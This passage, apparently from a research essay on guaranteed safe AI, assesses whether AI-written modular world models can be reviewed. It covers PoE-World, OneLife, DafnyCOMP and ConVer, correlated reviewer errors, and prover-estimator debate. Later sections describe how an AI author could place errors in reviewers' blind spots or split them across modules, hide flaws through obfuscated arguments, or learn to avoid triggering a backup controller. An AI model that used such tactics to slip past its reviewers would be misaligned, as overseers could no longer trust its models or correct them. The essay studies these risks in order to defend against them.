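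The investigators wanted lessons in time for the Mars Polar Lander, due to arrive that December. They recommended checking the units of all data passed between the two organisations, comparing the main navigation method with others, and drawing up a fault tree, with help from the nuclear industry if necessary. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Failure Board Releases Report* (1999) announced fault-tree analyses and daily calls among the measures. NASA lost the lander anyway. Checking units could not have prevented the loss if, as a later inquiry thought most likely, the unfolding legs triggered the touchdown sensors and the software therefore switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

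### What carries over to AI-written models

Modellers can directly adopt a rule from climate science and reject any tuned value that the module's own evidence doesn't support. This matters more if an AI system does the tuning, because it can try far more combinations than people can, and some will fit the historical record because their errors cancel.

These fields also had experience with the assembled system, which is harder to replace. Climate modellers knew the present climate and could run a coupled model for simulated centuries to see whether it drifted away. By 1978 nuclear engineers had several hundred reactor-years of operation to compare with their predictions, and the orbiter's navigators had months of tracking data. A world model for an unprecedented disaster can be checked only against ordinary years. Such tests are still worth running, since a model that drifts in ordinary years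 is unlikely to be right about extraordinary ones, but models A and B would both pass them.

Physical models have the advantage that energy and water can't appear from nowhere, so a reviewer can check the totals of an assembled climate model even for a future that nobody has observed. An economic model can at least ensure that every payment has a recipient, but this does little to predict how people will behave in a panic.

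Lewis and colleagues advised regulators not to rely on absolute probabilities from fault trees without adequate data and a way to quantify the uncertainty. They thought that even with poor data, the trees could show how accidents might unfold and sometimes put bounds on the risk. An assembled world model could be useful in the same way for events without precedent. But a safety specification that allows a disaster in at most one case in a million requires an absolute probability, or a well-justified upper bound on one.

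## How well do AI systems build modular world models?

Human specialists wrote the modules of climate models and reactor studies, but under the plans for guaranteed safe AI, AI systems would write most of a world model. Researchers have tried this in video games, where a language model writes the world model as a collection of small programs. Others have tested whether AI-written contracts, which state what each part of a program assumes and guarantees, fit together. Those tests involve software rather than world models, but they measure how well parts fit together more directly than the games do.

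### PoE-World

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, write world models of two Atari games. The name is short for "product of programmatic experts". Each expert is a short Python program about one regularity, for example that a player who touches a skull dies. The system builds a model as follows:

1. It receives less than a minute of recorded play. Other software has already turned each frame into a list of objects with positions and speeds.
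2. GPT-4o sees a few consecutive frames and lists possible reasons for what changed. It then turns each reason into a program that changes one property of one type of object.
3. The system reads each program as a probability distribution. The value that the program sets gets most of the probability, and the other values share the rest. If a program doesn't set a property, all values of that property count as equally likely.
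4. An optimiser gives each program a weight, chosen so that the combined model makes the recorded frames as probable as possible. Programs with a weight below 0.01 are dropped.
5. The agent plays the game with the help of the model, and the system repeats these steps with the new recordings.

If the programs give a value the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and have the weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the combined probability is proportional to

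p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Suppose a player can go left, stay or go right. One program, with a weight of 1, gives these moves probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Another, with a weight of 0.5, gives them 10, 80 and 10 per cent. Each probability is raised to the power of its program's weight, and the results for each move are multiplied together. This gives 0.8 × 0.1^0.5, or 0.25, for "left", 0.09 for "stay" and 0.03 for "right". Scaled to add up to one, these become 68, 24 and 8 per cent. A program that treats all moves as equally likely multiplies every product by the same factor, so it has no effect on the result.

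The programs read the history of the game instead of a shared hidden state. With a shared state, adding a variable such as how long the player has been falling would change the inputs of every program, including the one that determines whether the player is dead. Reading the history lets the system add a program without changing the others.

The finished model of one game has more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder, an older system that asks a language model for a single program, produced fewer than 100 lines for the same game. Its model let the player fly around the map and fire bullets, which don't exist in the game. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that such errors occur because a single program offers no way to give one faulty part less weight.

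### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

In Pong, a score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scores nothing until it collects a key, which takes at least a hundred actions. The researchers also made a Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a Montezuma's Revenge with a new map and more enemies. They gave no demonstrations of these variants. The table compares PoE-World with WorldCoder and PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error without a world model.

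| | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still loses badly at Pong, and PPO beats it easily after enough training. But PoE-World needs only a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 steps of play. The best evidence for its modules is that programs learned in one layout still worked in variants where the researchers rearranged the objects.

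The scores of 100 make the system look more reliable than it is. The planner ran three times on each initial world model, and only five of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge reached the key (four of nine on the variant). On random test frames from that game, the model predicted the whole next frame correctly 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder. That accuracy can be enough for an agent that replans every few moves, but not for a verifier that must approve a long plan in advance.

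GPT-4o also wrote constraints on the whole scene, such as that a player on a rope must line up with the rope's centre. A predicted scene counts as possible only if it satisfies at least one of these constraints. Without them, the planner reached the key in two of nine attempts instead of five, although the share of correctly predicted frames hardly changed. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck, but it fits Piriyakulkij and colleagues' suggestion that constraints make bad predictions just good enough for long plans.

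The way the system chooses constraints would be dangerous in a safety model. It deletes any constraint that accounts for less than 1 per cent of the observations. Every scene has to satisfy one of the remaining constraints, so a rare but real kind of scene can become impossible in the model.

Each model took about eight hours and $20 of GPT-4o calls. Human labour was a bigger burden, because the software that lists the objects on screen was unreliable and the researchers had to repair it by hand for each game. Outside games, somebody would similarly have to decide which quantities to measure.

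### OneLife

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *One Life to Learn*. Their system, OneLife, learns from a single episode of a survival game, without rewards or a human demonstration. In the game, Crafter-OO, the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies, whose movements are partly random. Crafter-OO is a version of the game Crafter, rebuilt so that a program can read its complete state as structured text.

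A language model is first told to explore the game and discover as many of its rules as possible. The system then compares each state with the next one and asks a language model to explain every change as a law with a precondition and an effect. For example, the law for mining stone applies when the player acts on a stone tile while carrying a pickaxe. It adds one stone to the player's inventory and replaces the tile with grass.

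OneLife multiplies weighted predictions, as PoE-World does, but uses a law only when its precondition holds. When the player crafts a sword, the optimiser doesn't adjust the weight of a law about mining. This matters because the state contains more than a hundred values, and most laws are unrelated to most of them.

In PoE-World's Pong tests, a player moving at random seldom hit the ball, so all the models looked about equally good. Random play would also rarely test the more unusual rules of the game Khan and colleagues used, so they wrote short scripted scenarios for each rule. Some gave the player everything an action needed, and others left something out to test whether the model predicted that the action would fail. At each step the model had to rank the true next state against 6 to 10 illegal ones, in which, for example, the player had crafted the wrong item or a cow had jumped across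 the map.

| How the model combines its laws | True state ranked first | Changes needed to correct the predicted state |
|---|---|---|
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |
| OneLife without fitted weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| PoE-World's method | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| Random model | 8.5% | 121.5 |

The first three rows use the same explorer and the same way of writing laws, so they differ only in how the system combines those laws. OneLife ranked the true state higher on average than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios. But it ranked the true state first less than 20% of the time.

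The two columns give different results for PoE-World's method, which needs less than a tenth as many corrections as the random model but ranks states hardly any better. Most of the state stays the same from one step to the next, so a model that predicts little change will be nearly right about the whole state even if it gets the one thing that changed wrong. The hospital model that missed nine out of ten total power losses had an excellent average fit for a similar reason.

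Khan and colleagues also had the model choose between two plans in each of three situations, such as fighting two zombies immediately or making a sword first. It chose the better plan all three times, which would happen one time in eight by random guessing. Its numerical estimates were less reliable. Fighting immediately did 1.0 units of damage per second, but the model predicted 1.67. This error doesn't matter when an agent only needs to choose the better plan, but it can matter for a safety specification, which usually sets a numerical limit.

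### Could people audit these modules?

Both papers select programs by how well they fit the data. Piriyakulkij and colleagues don't report that anyone reviewed their programs one by one, and in OneLife the optimiser pushes the weights of wrong laws towards zero. The modules are short enough to read, though. For example, OneLife's published law for zombies moves every nearby zombie one step towards the player but, unlike Crafter-OO's own function for moving objects, doesn't check whether the square ahead is free. A reviewer could find this omission by reading a single page of code, without running the model.

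Deciding what to do about a faulty module is harder. OneLife wrote one law in which skeletons always stay put and another in which they wander at random. Neither is right alone, but a weighted mixture may predict their movement quite well. A reviewer who compared each law with the game would reject both, leaving the model unable to predict how skeletons move.

The weights also make one module's effect depend on the others, a problem that modules with contracts avoid. Suppose the language model writes the same correct program twice, and each copy gives "left" a probability of 80 per cent. At full weight, together they would give 97 per cent, so the optimiser might give each a weight of one half, which brings the result back to 80. If a reviewer then deletes one copy as redundant, the other keeps its half weight and the prediction falls to 59 per cent. The modeller can refit the weights, but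 that may change how much every other program counts, including those reviewers have already approved.

Both systems also treat different properties as independent given the model's observations. Suppose a zombie always takes one step north, south, east or west, with equal probability. Its east–west position changes half the time, and so does its north–south position. A model that samples the two separately predicts a diagonal step a quarter of the time and no step another quarter, though neither ever happens.

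This is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of the hospital's two power supplies. Unless the temperature were among the observed quantities, a model built in either of these ways would also make this mistake, and no choice of weights could correct it. Constraints like those in PoE-World could rule out the diagonal step, but a double power failure is possible, and constraints can't give it the right probability.

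### Do AI-written contracts fit together?

In software, a program can check automatically whether parts fit together. In the programming language Dafny, programmers write a contract for each function, and a verifier tries to prove that every function meets its contract and that the contracts fit together. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, used Dafny to build DafnyCOMP, a set of 400 programs with two to five functions each. In 300 of them, the functions form a chain, each passing its result to the next. The best model produced a program that passed the verifier for only 2 per cent of these chains, even with eight attempts at each, and most models stayed below 1 per cent.

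A preprint of the same title, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), lists 13 models and describes the test on its original 300 chains. The researchers removed the contracts from programs that had passed the verifier and asked the models to rewrite them. With eight attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 7 per cent of the programs, Claude 4 Sonnet on 3.3 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 per cent and GPT-4.1 on none. Nearly all the answers were syntactically correct Dafny. The project's web page, *Local Success Does Not Compose*, still lists 99 per cent correct syntax and 7 per cent verified. The preprint also reports an often-repeated average of 3.69 per cent, which doesn't match its own results. Those average about 1.3 per cent at eight attempts.

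In one example from the preprint, a function correctly adds up the digits of a number, but the model leaves out the guarantee that the result is never negative. The next function assumes a non-negative input, so the verifier can't confirm that the assumption holds, and the whole program fails verification. Xu and colleagues used software to classify 900 failures, and people checked a tenth of the classifications. They attributed 39 per cent of the failures to fragile contracts of this kind. In another 22 per cent, contracts or intermediate claims contradicted the code, and in 14 per cent the model failed to carry through a proof by induction. The remaining quarter were timeouts, syntax errors and similar problems.

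Models can also contradict the code or lose track of an induction in a program with one function, so the low scores don't all come from joining parts. Scores would also be expected to fall simply because each program has more functions to get right. A model that handles single functions correctly 58 per cent of the time, as on an earlier benchmark, would get all the functions right in about 17 per cent of programs with the average 3.2 functions. The actual scores are far lower, but DafnyCOMP's functions are also harder, because the researchers chose them from roughly the most complex 30 per cent of their source. A fairer test would also score the models on the same functions one at a time.

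The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet translate the programs from Python into Dafny, one fragment at a time, with up to ten rounds of corrections in response to the verifier's messages. It produced a verified program in 564 of 1,200 cases, or 47 per cent. The same model later restored the missing contracts in only 3.3 per cent of the chosen programs. The tasks differ, since a translator can shape the code and the contracts to suit each other, but the gap suggests that a verifier's feedback helps a great deal. However, in the 2026 version, the difficulty persisted when the models used more computing time on each problem.

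The models named in the preprint date from 2024 and 2025, so its scores are out of date. Newer models have become much better at a related but easier task, filling in the hints a verifier needs to accept a given program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, reports that the best score on a benchmark of such tasks rose from about 68 to about 89 per cent. Between them, the models solved about 96 per cent of the tasks. Most of that progress concerns repairs within a program, so it doesn't show how well the newer models write contracts that fit together.

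### Working down from the property

ConVer avoids some of DafnyCOMP's difficulty by asking for less. Pirzada, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CONVER*, start with one property that the whole C program must have, and a language model writes contracts for the functions with that property in view. Each contract only has to include what the property needs. A conventional verifier then makes two checks:

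- Does the property hold if every function keeps its contract?
- Does the code of each function keep its contract?

The language model strengthens the contracts if they don't imply the property and weakens any contract that its function breaks. This repeats for up to ten rounds.

GPT-OSS 120b succeeded on 43 of 45 simple programs, most of them under 100 lines. Qwen3.5-Plus succeeded on 40 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 37. Nearly all of these successes took only one round. Two of the three models did slightly better when the system organised the verifier's feedback into examples to learn from. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse because it wrote more contracts with syntax errors, which filled its list of examples with useless entries.

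Success rates were lower on harder programs. Each of the three models solved two or three of the six programs that parse security certificates, and six or seven of the 11 with difficult loops or recursion. In another test, on 24 programs of roughly 2,000 to 4,300 lines, the verifier alone solved 10 and ConVer solved 11 to 15, depending on the language model. Pirzada and colleagues conclude that the quality of the contracts, not the power of the verifier, limits the success rate.

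These results are far better than DafnyCOMP's, but the two aren't directly comparable because ConVer's programs are simpler, its contracts serve only one property, and it gets feedback. The researchers also left out properties that its verifier can't express. World modellers could still copy the approach. In the block of flats, they would start from the rule that no bedroom may fall below 16 °C and work out what the boiler module must guarantee to meet it. But a contract written for one rule may be useless for another, such as a limit on the gas bill.

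In four or five of the 45 programs, the language model's contracts implied the property, but at least one function, usually one with many loops, didn't satisfy its contract. ConVer catches these errors because its verifier can compare each contract with the code. If an AI system writes that a generator carries 800 kW for three days, there is no code to compare this with, and somebody has to test the generator. Contracts that are too strong are therefore more dangerous in world modelling than in software. Contracts that don't fit together are less dangerous, because a program can detect the gap and withhold certification.

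### Contracts in ordinary language

Much of what experts know about the world exists only in ordinary language, so it would be useful if modules' contracts could be written that way too. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, tested such contracts on C programs, looking for memory errors such as using memory after the program has released it. A language model summarised what each function needs and does, starting with functions that call no others. It then checked each function against the summaries of the functions it calls. For comparison, the same model judged each program after reading all its code at once.

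The table adds up the paper's preliminary results for three groups of test programs, about 2,550 cases per model. It counts a detected bug as a positive, as the paper's scoring and discussion do, although the paper at one point defines a positive as a program that has the required property.

| | False alarms: all at once | False alarms: by function | Missed bugs: all at once | Missed bugs: by function |
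|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 267 | 307 | 18 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 106 | 277 | 218 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 490 | 364 | 65 | 113 |

When working function by function, Claude and Qwen missed fewer bugs but raised more false alarms, and Gemini did the opposite. The three models together made 1,164 mistakes both with and without this method. For a safety check, Claude and Qwen's results are an improvement, since a missed bug usually does more harm than a false alarm. Gemini's missed bugs rose by almost three quarters, so a team would have to test the method on its own model before relying on it.

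The benefit was clearest in the group that includes real-world programs such as device drivers, where all three models missed fewer bugs when they worked function by function. Qwen's misses there fell from 44 to 9. Li and Song think summaries help most when a program is too complicated for the model to follow in one reading. A large world model would also be too complicated to follow that way.

On a slightly larger set of cases, a conventional verifier called CPAchecker gave no wrong answers but left 247 cases undecided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided every case, with 354 false alarms and 4 missed bugs, and GPT-5.4 had 230 false alarms and 165 missed bugs. A world model's verifier can work around a module marked "undecided", for instance by assuming the worst about it, but not around one that a language model has wrongly approved.

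Li and Song warn that a mistake in one summary can also spread. If a summary omits a condition, every function that relies on that summary inherits the omission, and no formal check compares the summary with the code.

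## Does the review work when the AI is more capable than the reviewers?

Suppose an AI system delivers a world model of 300 modules. Five per cent of them have a serious defect, and the people who review them catch 90 per cent of these defects. On average, 15 modules are defective before the review and 1.5 after it. If defects and misses occur independently, the chance that no serious defect remains is

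(1 − 0.05 × 0.1)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

or about 22 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, reviewers could miss only about one defect in 1,500.

### Can people keep up?

A catch rate of 90 per cent assumes that reviewers have time to read every module carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when they don't. It follows 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

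The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

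Engineers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss many defects. The result would be less reassuring for a model of rare disasters, because its errors seldom show up in daily use.

If people read only 68 per cent of the 300 modules and nobody checked the rest, 5.8 defects would remain on average. The chance of none remaining would be about 0.3 per cent.

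A safety project could require people to read every module before it is used. If three experts each spent two days on every module, 300 modules would take about eight person-years, which a government could easily fund. A model of 30,000 modules would take about 800 person-years, and the AI system might rewrite much of the model before the experts finished.

### Adding more reviewers

If a second reviewer also catches 90 per cent of the defects, and its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, the two together miss only 1 per cent. The chance that no defect remains in any of the 300 modules then rises to 86 per cent, and a third such reviewer would raise it to 98.5 per cent. This makes AI reviewers appealing, since a project can run as many as it likes.

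But some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose 1 in 20 defects gets past every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses about 5 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer alone still catches about 90 per cent. But two together leave 0.8 defects on average, and adding more reviewers can't bring that average below 0.75. The chance that no defects remain never exceeds 47 per cent. Multiplying the miss rates is a mistake here, as it was for the hospital's two power supplies, because a subtle defect can get past all the reviewers just as a hot day can make both supplies fail.

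### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have tried a similar form of redundancy. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and chooses the output by vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, without communicating with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than independent programs would have. A later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

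Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

Many of the programs made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The answer depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in the work of several agents.

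Voting still reduced failures: on average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting therefore worked well against mistakes that only one program in a group made, but it couldn't correct mistakes that most of the group shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 contest-style programming problems. The study used twelve models, many small or fairly old. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain. Asking a model to reason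 step by step or to find an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

Failures also coincided more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed. That is a bad sign for safety reviews, which matter most in unusual conditions.

### Do language models share their mistakes?

Reviewing takes judgement as well as programming, so tests of knowledge are also relevant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

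If that trend continues, better AI reviewers will catch more errors individually but add less to one another. Nogueira and colleagues found, more hopefully, that the failures of their stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two results may not conflict, because Kim and colleagues asked whether two models that both fail give the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues asked whether models fail on the same tests. The second question matters more for a review, since a defect survives if every reviewer misses it, even if they miss it for different reasons.

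A majority vote is a poor way to use AI reviewers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models gave the right answer to 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model managed 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but it was often outvoted. Reviewers can instead point to the defects they see, so that somebody can check whether each objection is correct. A project that investigates every objection will miss a defect only if all its reviewers miss it, but it must also spend time on many false alarms.

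People and AI systems seem to notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI reviewer. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct. A project that already has two AI reviewers would therefore probably gain more from adding a human reviewer than from adding a third AI system.

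### When the author knows more than the reviewer

Kim and colleagues also had some models mark other models' answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it got wrong.

A weaker reviewer of an AI-written module has the same two problems, and the second gets worse as the author improves. Suppose the author is wrong on 1 per cent of points and the reviewer on 5 per cent. Even if their mistakes never coincide, the reviewer is wrong in five out of six disagreements. The people in charge will notice that most objections are wrong and may start to dismiss them, including the one in six that identifies a real error the review was meant to catch.

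A reviewer can avoid this by checking the module against measurements instead of her own opinion. If the module predicts that a pump will fail on one day in 100 and it failed on 12, she can see the mismatch without knowing as much as the author. This only works where measurements exist, and there are none for a disaster that has never happened.

### Mistakes that the author chooses

Reviewers' average catch rate is a poor guide to how many defects they will catch when an author has chosen those defects to escape notice. If reviewers never ask in which season a failure rate was measured, an AI system trying to get a certain plan approved can put all its errors in rates measured in the wrong season, and the reviewers will catch none of them. Planting known defects can test reviewers only on the kinds of defects that somebody has thought of.

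The author could also divide an error among several modules, so that each part is too small for any single reviewer to object to. The small errors in the five safeguard modules together made an explosion look 32 times less likely than it was.

If developers reward an AI system for writing modules that reviewers accept, it learns which modules they accept, including those with errors they overlook. Its errors then gather in the reviewers' blind spots, even if the system has no secret plans and no one intended this. If a copy of the same system does the reviewing, the copy is likely to have the same blind spots, and the same aims if the system has any.

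### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate is a proposed way for people to judge AI systems that know more than they do. One AI system defends an answer by splitting it into smaller claims. A second picks the claim it considers false, and the first splits that claim further. They repeat this until a person can judge a single small point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a long piece of code. After several exchanges, the person may only have to check which version of a software library is installed. Like modular review, debate lets people judge a large whole by looking at small parts.

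In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness of debate that had emerged in experiments, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts that all look sound. One part must be wrong, but nobody can work out which.

The standard example is a very large number N, the product of two secret prime numbers. A quick test shows that N is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges, and asserts that none of them contains a factor of N. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but no known method finds the factors of such a large number in a reasonable time, so the honest debater can only guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits that range into ten smaller ones, and the honest debater has to guess again.

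A world model could hide a flaw in the same way. Suppose an AI system divides the claim that a dam is safe into 300 modules on topics such as soil, rainfall and gates, and reviewers pass them all. An experienced dam engineer is convinced that the conclusion is false but can't say which module is at fault. If the project accepts every model in which nobody has located a flaw, it will build the dam. It could instead reject every model that an expert distrusts, but then it would also reject correct models whose conclusions are surprising.

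Climate modellers could usually overcome this problem because they had time and because nobody had deliberately hidden errors in their models. They saw their coupled models drift, and over three decades they traced the drift to particular components.

### What prover-estimator debate answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits the claim into parts. Another, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen part, and at the end a person judges one small claim. The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's errors, but only if it correctly predicted their direction.

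Suppose neither side can tell which of the ten ranges contains a factor of the large number. The estimator gives each assertion a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever range the prover picks, her assertion about it is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. After the next split he is off by about 1 point. The prover gains almost nothing from her trick, even though the estimator never factored the number.

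Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can always hold a dishonest prover to a low average reward, using computing power comparable to hers. This holds even if nobody can locate the flaw. An honest prover can also win, but only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the following is true, however the errors in its parts coincide:

if each part is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρε

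For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if ten of those 40 are wrong. If someone picks the ten at random, each of the 40 has a one in four chance of being wrong and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4, which makes the argument quite stable for one with 60 parts.

A safety argument that needs all its modules to be right is much less stable. If it splits into two halves that must both hold, ρ is 2. Seven rounds of splitting produce 128 modules, and the factors multiply to 2⁷ = 128. By the paper's formula, the number of debates needed to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones during training grows with this product. Debate then saves no work over checking every module. It would help more if the model had many separate pieces of evidence supporting the same conclusion.

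The theorem also concerns average rewards during training, so it gives an AI system a reason to be honest but doesn't certify any particular answer. It assumes that the person who judges the final claim judges correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle systematic human errors and whether the method works with real language models. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version. Outside readers would have to be very careful to find such an error, even in a short proof by people who were trying to be clear.

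### Who reviews the choice of modules?

The AI system that writes a world model also decides how to divide it into modules and which of them to connect. Specialists who each review a single module can overlook a missing connection, as the heating engineer and the electrician did with the tenants' plug-in heaters. The system could therefore hide one module's effect on another by leaving out the connection between them.

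Somebody has to review how the model is divided into modules. The simplest way is to treat "nothing else affects this quantity" as a claim with its own evidence and its own reviewer. Nobody can prove such a claim by listing everything in the world, but one counterexample refutes it, and people are fairly good at thinking of counterexamples in fields they know. A second AI system could propose its own division for comparison, but if the two systems learned from similar data, they may well leave out the same things.

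An AI more capable than its reviewers may predict best with quantities that no profession has defined. For example, it might forecast epidemics with a variable that combines age, travel and sleep in a way no epidemiologist has used. Reviewers can test how well the variable predicted past epidemics, but they can't draw on experience to judge whether it will keep working when a new virus or policy changes the conditions. The project could require familiar concepts, which would keep the modules readable but might make the model less accurate. It would also have to check that terms such as "contact rate" keep their usual epidemiological meaning through to the last module.

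### How planners find the model's mistakes

Even if a model is written honestly, an AI system that uses it to plan can end up exploiting its errors. Suppose a planner looks for the cheapest heating plan that the verifier accepts, and small errors in the modules let through one in every 10,000 plans that would leave a flat freezing. If an engineer proposed a single bad plan, the verifier would almost certainly reject it, but a planner that tries a million bad plans will find about 100 that pass. Heating less saves money, so some of these are probably cheaper than any safe plan, and the planner will choose one of them even if it doesn't know the plan is bad.

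The same problem affects predicted benefits. Suppose 1,000 plans would each really cost £1,000 a month, and the model's estimates are typically off by £20, with normally distributed errors. The plan that looks cheapest will appear to cost about £935. With a million plans, it will appear to cost about £903, though it will still cost £1,000. The more plans a planner compares, the more errors in the model exaggerate the benefits of the one it picks. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

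Tests on past data give little protection because the data covers only the ordinary ways people heated the building in past winters. The planner may choose something nobody has tried, such as running the boiler only in short bursts at night. WorldCoder's model of a video game let the player fly, and a planner using this model would naturally plan a route through the air.

It therefore matters whether reviewers have established a limit on the model's worst-case error or only on its average error. If the model never misjudges the risk of any plan by more than 0.001, its error on the plan the planner picks is also at most 0.001, however long the planner searched. If the model is off by 0.001 on average, its error on the chosen plan may be far larger. Most testing measures average error, so a model that was safe with one planner can become unsafe with a better one, even if no module changes.

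### What the defenders reply

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI don't claim it would work however capable the AI is. Ammann aims it at systems that could help criminals do large-scale harm or exploit human psychology, but that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This limit is sensible, because no model that people have audited will include physics that people don't know. But developers would need to recognise when a system was about to exceed the limit, and stop relying on the scheme before it did.

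Another reply is that checking a proof doesn't get harder when its author gets cleverer. A short, well-tested program can check a proof of a million lines, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI system is. This is a good answer for the verifier and the contracts between modules, but it doesn't cover the proof's assumptions about the real world. For AI systems more capable than people, these assumptions would have to be few and simple enough for people to compare with evidence. Dalrymple hopes they will be, saying that good scientific theories are short.

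Defenders of this approach rely on imprecise models to guard against the planner. If a model's range includes everything that could really happen under every plan, the planner will find nothing to exploit, however long it searches. A range that covers 99 per cent of past observations is not enough, because the planner is likely to end up in the remaining 1 per cent. Reviewers would have to justify the range for plans that they can't foresee. The laws of heat flow may be enough to justify it for a boiler, but it is hard to see what could justify it for a model of how people respond to an AI system that understands them better than the modellers do.

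Ammann also suggests restricting the planner's output. If the planner has to prove that its answer is the only one that meets the specification, it can only give that answer or decline. Its output then carries at most one bit, which leaves no room for hidden messages. Where that is too strict, one could instead limit how many answers it may choose from. This works well against a planner that would use its choice among equally good plans to pursue its own aims. It doesn't remove the optimiser's curse, because the plan that provably scores best may do so only because of a mistake in the model. It also can't restrict the author of the world model, because many models fit the same evidence and the author has to pick one.

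Engineers could also compare predictions with measurements while a plan is running, and switch to a backup controller when the two diverge. This works only if the harm shows up in the measurements early enough for the backup to prevent it, as a falling bedroom temperature would. The comparison would miss a plan that slowly wears out a part that has no sensor, and a planner that has learned which deviations trigger the backup may settle on such a plan because nothing interrupts it.

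A project could have the world model written by a weaker AI system that people understand fairly well, and use the more capable system only for planning. People would then have less reason to fear that the system writing the model was deceiving them. But the planner would know things about the world that the model leaves out, and would be very good at finding plans that exploit those gaps. If the more capable system also writes the model, the model will probably be more accurate, but its accuracy will depend on the honesty of the system it was supposed to check.

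## Which checks find interactions, and what do they cost?

Reviewers can check several modules together, or the whole assembled model, without reading all of it. The simplest safeguard is for the verifier to stop multiplying failure rates as if failures were independent, which requires no extra reading.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

If one event has probability p and another has probability q, then however the two are connected,

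max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ chance of both ≤ min(p, q)

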